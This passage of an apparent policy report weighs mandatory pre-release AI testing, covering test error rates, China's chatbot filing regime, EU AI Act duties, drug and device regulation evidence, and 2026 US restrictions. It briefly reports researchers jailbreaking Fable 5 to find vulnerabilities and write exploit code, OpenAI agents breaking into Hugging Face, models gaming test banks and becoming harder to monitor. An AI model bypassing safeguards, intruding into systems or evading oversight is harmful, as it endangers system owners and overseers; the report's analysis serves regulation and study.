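Of the 939 models that pass, eight are dangerous, or about 0.9%. The rate among all models before testing was 2%, so a pass cuts the risk by a little more than half. A failure raises it almost tenfold, to about 20%. A 0.9% risk is still far too high if the danger is an epidemic.

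The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which would also differ between groups of models. If 20% of frontier models were dangerous and the test worked equally well on them, only a quarter of the models that failed would be safe, but nearly 10% of those that passed would be dangerous. The test would then give much better grounds for stopping the release of a model that failed, but worse grounds for allowing the release of one that passed.

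In both cases, it makes sense to follow a failure with a closer examination before blocking a model for long. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about seven of the 12 dangerous models would fail again, but only two or three of the 49 safe ones. About three-quarters of the models that failed twice would then be dangerous. The other five dangerous models would pass the second test, and a regulator that cleared them would let through 13 of the 20 dangerous models in total.

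But two tests are often not independent. If both use the same benchmark, or give the model the same weak tools, they will tend to miss the same dangers and raise the same false alarms. It would be better to spend the extra money on a different kind of examination, such as having experts attack the model for several weeks or reading the company's internal records. Better elicitation would also help with the models that pass. If it raised the share of dangerous models caught by the first test from 60% to 90%, only two of the original 20 would get through, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous would fall to about 0.2%.

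## What mandatory testing has done to releases in China and the European Union

China and the European Union both require developers of generative AI to test their systems. In China, a company normally must satisfy the internet regulator before it can open a chatbot to the public. In the EU, the developer of a powerful model must test it and report to the European Commission, but can release it without waiting for a reply. If required testing keeps useful products from people, the effect should be easier to find in China.

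### China's assessment and filing

The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in practice almost any chatbot or image generator that the public can use. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

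The article does not state that a company must finish all this before launch. It refers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after a service began. But officials were soon testing chatbots before launch and could keep them offline until the answers were acceptable, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous piece by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Among scholars, Angela Huyue Zhang described this as a registration system, while Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, the duty to register became close to a duty to get permission, even though the wording of the law had not changed.

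A company usually goes through these steps:

1. It files the service's algorithm under the older rules. This is largely a formality, though AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the market, allows 40 working days for it.
2. It tests its own model and writes a self-assessment report. It attaches its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
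3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC these documents and test accounts for the unreleased service. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
4. The provincial office passes the application up to the national regulator, as the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains. A successful service gets a filing number, which the company must display to users.

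An application that only calls a model already on the register has a lighter duty, and registers with the local office.

It is unclear who does the testing in the third step. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had contracted it out, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. Accounts also differed on whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the documents.

### What the Chinese tests look for

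The main guide to passing is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it the "de facto compliance benchmark" for registering large models. The standard lists 31 risks and sets a pass mark of 90%, and an annex of reference methods adds three banks of test questions.

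| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The first eight risks concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The next nine are kinds of discrimination. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, which cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable answers in medical services. Bit Wise's sources all expected the officials' own tests to concentrate on prohibited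 content too.

The last row of the table limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. These questions cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so to pass, a chatbot has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than refuse the subject altogether.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, which are the main concerns of the American bills. Some dangerous requests might count as terrorism or violence, but a 90% pass mark is poorly suited to them. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, and one of those could contain usable instructions for making a pathogen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that China could extend its assessments to more severe threats.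 For now, the system provides much better evidence about release delays than about whether mandatory tests prevent catastrophes.

A high score may also overstate how well a model behaves. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. If a company trained its model on the questions it later used for the assessment, the model could learn those answers without becoming more reliable on new questions. The annex provides for monthly updates to the question banks to limit this, and officials can ask their own questions.

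Besides the questions, the annex calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and all this takes staff. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which helped draft the standard, can afford that staff more easily than a start-up can.

### How long companies wait in China

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is the best available estimate, but it comes from the officials responsible for the process. Companies elsewhere may wait longer because officials there have less practice; Beijing had 216 filed models by that February, more than anywhere else in the country. If a company finished the algorithm filing first, and that took the full 40 working days, the two procedures would take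 about four months together.

The number of filed services on the register rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and to 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, so the system has not kept most Chinese developers off the market.

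But these totals cannot rule out that the rules deterred some products, because the government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since a company can always change its model and try again. A company that gave up after five rounds would therefore not appear in the totals, nor would one that read the standard and never applied. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which only about 45% had been filed. This count does not show how many were stuck, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

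Companies can also avoid the review by changing their plans. Bit Wise thought that some might sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad first. A chatbot on the register would count as a success even if its developer had first removed features or topics that users would have valued.

Other companies may launch without complying. In July 2026 the regulator reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a campaign against abuses in AI applications, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two registers in October. The products may have broken rules unrelated to filing, but the registers are clearly a poor count of what is on the Chinese market.

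Apple waited much longer than two months. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. China approved it in July 2026, and Apple was reportedly going to work with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026). That October, Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said a test version would come out that month without the AI-powered Siri (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026).

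Testing alone does not explain the whole two years, because Apple also needed Chinese partners and may have applied long after the American launch. Its filing number includes the digits 20250616, which look like a date in June 2025. If Apple applied then, approval took about 13 months, but the number could mark some other step.

### The EU's duties for powerful models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a lower threshold than in most of the American bills. According to CSIS, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act lets developers do the evaluation themselves.

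The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Code goes further than the Act by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluators examine a model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already accepted as safe, or if they cannot find suitably qualified evaluators. Industry groups objected that the rule went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

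Both exceptions make delay less likely, since a company doesn't have to wait indefinitely for an evaluator or commission a new examination for every small improvement. But the company itself first decides whether its new model is similar enough, or whether an evaluator is good enough. A company in a hurry could use either exception to avoid a test that might have found a problem.

Suppose a signatory wants to release a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. It would complete its evaluations, arrange external ones unless an exception applied, and write a Safety and Security Model Report explaining why it considered the risks acceptable. It would have to give this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, by the day of release. If it was acting in good faith and sent an interim report on time, it could send the full one as late as 22 March, 15 working days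 after release. In either case, the company could release the model on 1 March even if the AI Office had not yet read the report.

Under the EU rules, a developer does not need the European Commission's consent to release a model, but the Commission can examine the model and order its withdrawal.

The practical difference could shrink if companies became afraid to launch while the AI Office still had questions. A regulator without the power to license a product can still persuade a company to wait, as happened with Google's chatbot Bard in 2023. But waiting would be the company's decision, and a rival could decide to launch.

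### What the Commission has enforced

The model duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, explains that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models even before release, though this power does not oblige developers to wait for an evaluation.

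The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the British institute had more than 100 technical staff. The office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

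The AI Office began enforcement by sending formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about the duties that apply only to them.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with actual incidents. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder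 to monitor.

In an open letter from the same month, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, market removal and fines. By early December, the Commission had not publicly used any of those powers against a general-purpose model. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, for example about their use of computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare.

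The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are closer to approval before release. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, though it can often do the assessment itself. These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

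National governments were also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for supervision. If the high-risk rules had started on time, some companies might have had nobody to ask what the rules required.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have kept several well-known AI products out of the EU for months. The table lists the reasons companies or regulators offered at the time.

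| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Reason given | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator had not received enough information | Privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No detailed public reason | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' public posts | Privacy |
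| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Duties to make products work with those of rivals | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law named | Unclear |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Extra engineering to work with rivals' products | Competition |

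Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for both of its delays. That law requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their products to competitors and has nothing to do with AI safety testing. Meta gave a vaguer reason when it announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming image-reading models, but Axios reported that the problem was how to train on Europeans' data under privacy law, not the AI Act.

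The launch dates are also evidence against blaming the AI Act's model duties. Six of the seven products first launched before those duties began to apply in August 2025. The seventh, the AirPods feature, launched a month later, but Apple blamed a different law. OpenAI also held Sora back from the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, and launched it there and in the EU on the same day.

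Companies may still have delayed products because they expected the AI Act to cause trouble. Even before a law takes effect, a company unsure of its duties under it might launch first in a country with fewer requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI could have had such worries and not mentioned them. Meta and Apple, however, were criticising European regulation when they announced their delays, so they had a reason to make the law look as burdensome as possible. Their explanations help identify which law was involved in each delay, but they are weak evidence of how much of the delay that law made unavoidable.

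Even a delay caused by the AI Act might have nothing to do with evaluations. Since August 2026, providers of new image and video generators have had to put a machine-readable mark on their output from launch, while generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. If a company postponed a launch to finish its watermark, an opponent of mandates could fairly blame regulation for the delay, but not audits.

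### How much delay to attribute to testing

In China, required testing and paperwork together seem to delay the launch of an ordinary public AI service by about two months, and perhaps four. The delay from testing can't be separated from the delay from paperwork, and the average leaves out companies that never finished the process.

The wait probably does not recur with every new version. The Chinese standard requires developers to repeat an in-house safety assessment after an important update, but it does not require another government test. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to just one filed service, although Chinese developers update their models often. By reviewing the service once, China seems to have avoided most of the recurring delay that opponents of mandates fear, but it lets later versions through with much less official scrutiny.

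No documented late launch in the EU can be firmly attributed to the required evaluation of general-purpose models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for such models began. This suggests that the duties did not delay GPT-5's European release relative to its American one.

A comparison of launch dates could miss a delay, because a developer that wants one worldwide launch might hold a model back everywhere while it finishes work for the AI Office. Researchers would need to know when the model was otherwise ready, and only the company can tell them that. The Commission can fine companies only from August 2026, so earlier launches provide little evidence of how companies behave when they can be fined.

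Regulators in China and the EU could supply much of the missing evidence. The CAC could publish the date of each application, the number of test rounds and the number of applications that companies abandoned. The AI Office, which receives a report on each new model from the companies that signed the Code, could publish how often those companies used external evaluators, how long the evaluations took and how often a company claimed one of the exceptions. Neither regulator could count the products that companies never tried to launch, so researchers would also have to ask developers what they dropped and compare the answers with what the same companies released elsewhere.

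## Evidence from medicines, medical devices and mobile apps

Nobody can yet count the AI products that Chinese and European rules deterred. Economists have tried to count lost products in other industries, where the records go back much further. Well-known studies of medicines and mobile apps found large losses, but a study of heart stents found that the benefits of more than a year of extra testing outweighed the harm from the delay.

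### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had up to 180 days to reject a new drug whose maker had not shown that it was safe. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a drug did what they claimed, gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the time limit.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many fewer new drugs reached patients because of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model from 15 years of earlier data, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. American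 introductions also fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to about half of it in 1966–71, which makes a worldwide shortage of discoveries a less likely explanation.

A fall in the number of new drugs would do no harm if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing new drugs as they learned that the drugs did not work. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, 8.3%, after four years as after one. From such figures, he estimated that patients wasted $0.4 million on ineffective new drugs in the first year, compared with benefits of about $43 million. He put the net loss from the law at $330–400 million a year, roughly equal to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

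The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is the assumption that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. A useless drug can keep selling if patients would have recovered without it. Peltzman's own check against the American Medical Association's reviews gives some reason for doubt. On a deliberately harsh reading of those reviews, the reviewers questioned whether eight of 80 drugs from 1960–62 worked at all, but only two of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman argued that waste had fallen only in proportion to the benefits, as it would have under an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

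Other economists soon took up the argument, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment on the paper. But according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation.

Peltzman's paper also leaves out drug safety, the issue in the thalidomide disaster that helped the law pass. European women who had taken the drug gave birth to babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments. The disaster is therefore a good argument for checking safety before sale, but a poor one for requiring the proof of effectiveness that Congress added.

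This matters for AI because most proposals for approval before release, like the older law, would require proof of safety but not of usefulness. The United States kept out thalidomide and still got about 40 new drugs a year under a safety review with a 180-day limit. Peltzman's results are much stronger evidence against a long, open-ended review than against a short one limited to safety.

Later evidence also suggests that speed matters. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Companies still tested those vaccines in large trials before offering them to the public, so the episode supports faster testing rather than no testing.

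### How much testing of heart stents was worth the wait

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules for stents between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, generally from randomised trials with thousands of patients. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certified safety and performance, usually from smaller, cheaper trials.

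European doctors had on average 39 stents to choose from, and American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe. But American doctors had more evidence about the stents they used. About 86% of stents sold in the United States had a published trial before launch, compared with 20% in Europe, and the typical number of patients was 1,313, compared with 280 in Europe.

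Grennan and Town had data on the monthly price and usage of each stent at 788 hospitals. Some stents already on sale in Europe were going through American trials. European doctors' use of these stents became steadier as results came out, as we would expect if trials produce useful information. Use also rose, which suggests that doctors disliked uncertainty. Use of the stents that were not in trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from having a stent on the market, probably because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' later health.

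The researchers then estimated how much doctors valued quality and certainty, and simulated the European market with longer trials. Doctors learned more about a stent with each extra month of testing, but each month also delayed the launch and cost the maker $1.6 million, which could make some stents unprofitable. The best policy required 16 or 17 months more testing than Europe did and raised patients' benefits by 5–7%. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from that policy. Europe had less to gain, about 2–3%, because its doctors could already read the results of American trials.

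This is close to the opposite of Peltzman's conclusion. It also weakens Peltzman's method, because steady sales are weak evidence of whether a product works if doctors don't learn from using it. But the two studies cover different products and decades, and doctors may have found it easier to judge a new painkiller than a new stent.

Testing may even increase use. In Grennan and Town's model, only 12.5% of the patients examined would have received a stent if stents had not been tested, compared with 24% under the European rules. This estimate goes well beyond their data, since Europe and the United States always required some testing. But hospitals and banks might also distrust untested AI systems and use them less.

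The most useful results for AI come from changing the model's assumptions one at a time. The ranges below reflect different assumptions about how many makers would drop out as testing became more expensive.

| Assumption | Best extra testing beyond EU rules | Gain to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 5–7% |
| Stents vary half as much in quality | 1–5 months | 0.1–0.2% |
| Stents vary twice as much in quality | 19 months | 12–14% |
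| Trials are one-fifth as informative | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials are five times as informative | 10–12 months | 14–15% |

A long wait is worthwhile only if products differ a lot and tests can detect the differences. If current tests for dangerous AI abilities are as weak as the trials in the fourth row, the best wait under this model would be almost zero. With much better tests, the best wait would be shorter than in the main estimate, and the benefits would more than double. Spending money on better AI tests could therefore do more good than a longer review with the existing ones.

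However, the model counts benefits only to the patients who might receive a stent. The worst AI harms would fall mostly on people who had never used the product, so even a weak test might justify some delay. The study also can't show what happens without a safety requirement, because both regions had one.

Grennan and Town also simulated better monitoring after sale. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would need no testing beyond the European requirement, and total benefits would rise by 15–18%. AI developers that run their models on their own servers have much better records of use than stent makers had. This advantage favours early release with close monitoring for common and minor faults.

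### The wait for the first device of its kind

Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School used about 30 years of data to study how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first device of its type spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the others. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Stern estimated that the delay cost $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

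Fierce Biotech reports that small private companies, those with revenues under $500 million, made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of new types of device. The delay may be one reason, since small companies have less money to cover their expenses while they wait. They may also find it harder to pay for the research behind a new type of device, and the percentages don't show how much each factor matters.

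Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern distinguished uncertainty about how a device works from uncertainty about what an application should contain, and suggested that regulators could reduce the delay by publishing timely guidance. An AI regulator could do this cheaply by publishing a description of the evidence it wants before the first developer applies. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which applies Stern's distinction to medical software, found that a lack of knowledge could keep manufacturers, especially start-ups, out of the market.

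Regulation sometimes favours the first entrant instead of penalising it. Earlier studies of drugs found that pioneers were approved faster, which Stern (2013) noted lengthened their time without competitors. Drug regulation may still have favoured large companies in other ways. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that regulation had raised the costs and risks of research, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinationals.

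Some evidence also supports removing approval requirements from less dangerous products. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of research by Parker Rogers, argues that deregulating medical devices can increase innovation, lower prices and make the products safer. It estimates that extending this deregulation to 2,500 types of medium-risk device could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year, if the same relationship held for all of them. In AI, this evidence is more relevant to ordinary chatbots and business software than to models that could help someone build a weapon.

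### A privacy law and the app market

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It required developers to obtain consent for using personal data, protect the data and respond to users' requests, and they faced large fines if they failed. It did not require anyone to test an app before release. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effect of a broad compliance burden, including on one-person businesses.

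In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and reduced launches of new ones by 47.2%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit the business.

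Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss may have mattered little. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers could not predict which ones would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps, without counting the value of better privacy.

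Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google began removing outdated and poor-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served many of the same users, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much the same as before the law.

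This seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found that their number roughly halved on Apple's store too. But the law covered developers anywhere who handled Europeans' data, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Something else that affected both stores could have caused part of the fall.

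The study gives reason to be wary of imposing AI duties on every small developer. If a rule deterred half of new AI products, some of those would probably have become popular, and nobody could know which ones. The study is much less relevant to bills like the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties would fall only on the largest developers.

### How AI differs from these products

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, so its maker can spread the cost of a long trial over many years of sales. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trials of 27 innovative medical devices lasted a median of three years. An AI model tested for that long would be obsolete before release. Even Stern's additional 7.2 months, which is 6% of a ten-year product life, would be longer than the whole life of a model replaced after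 six months. Rapid change is therefore a reason to keep tests before release short, and to repeat them when a new version is substantially different.

Delay can also reduce investment. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes an economic model in which slow assessments discourage device makers because their patents keep running while they wait. The proposed remedy is a three-year patent extension for the riskiest devices, which the model predicts would raise development effort by about 13%. A legislature could not compensate an AI developer this way if the developer's main advantage was a few months' lead over its rivals.

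Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, so researchers can count the injuries in a trial. But trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injured one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,313 people would have only about a 12% chance of including even one such injury. The worst AI harms are even harder to test for, because they may depend on one malicious user among millions. But waiting for evidence from real use is dangerous, since the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. That danger favours testing for catastrophic harms before release, even though the tests are poor.

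A chatbot's developer can usually correct a fault within hours, whereas a drug company can't quickly send a revised pill to patients who have already taken the old one. This weakens the case for delaying a chatbot's release over bad tax advice or a clumsy filter. The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models, which are harder to recall than medicines because a drug company can at least ask pharmacies to return unsold pills.

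New drugs also spread more slowly than new AI models can. Doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient at a time, and early reports of harm can reach them while most patients are still taking something else. A company with hundreds of millions of users can switch them all to a new model in a day. If the model has a serious fault that the company missed, many people may encounter it before anyone has time to report it, which is a reason to test the model before release or to start with fewer users.

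## How the United States restricted model releases in 2026 without a testing law

In 2026, the Trump administration restricted releases of frontier models even though no American law required developers to have them tested before release. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, and the public could not use Fable 5 for 19 days. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers for 13 days at the White House's request.

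### Mythos and the June executive order

Anthropic voluntarily imposed the year's first well-known restriction. It unveiled Mythos on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could study its hacking abilities and strengthen their defences. Government agencies wanted access too, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although the Pentagon had recently blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic did not offer the public a model of this class until 9 June.

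By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, and the White House was considering an executive order on new models. President Trump was due to sign one on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

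The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
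3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the review as lasting up to 30 days before public release. But under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, and there is no limit on how long partners can have a model before everyone else. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for another month, the public would wait about 60 days. The order covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify for review.

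The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. This statement does not ban licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

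Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

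In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had given only verbal evidence. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

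Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has given outsiders little information with which to dispute it. Sexton wrote in August that the administration had not explained why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe.

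The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. It applied to foreigners, so an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also cut off people the government presumably wanted to help. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban covered cyber defenders working for America's international partners.

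The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, after 14 days, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

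By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks to it quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Fable 5's users then get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and had made that margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Some of the disruption to users continued after the 19-day suspension ended.

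According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department had suspended a product whose original safeguards impressed the department's own testers. The government had also helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. Sexton notes that the officials who heard about Amazon's discovery had not taken part in the earlier evaluations.

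The confusion arose partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. Anthropic is not the ideal author of such a scale, because it has just lost a product for 19 days, but officials could have used even a rough scale to explain their decision.

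### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

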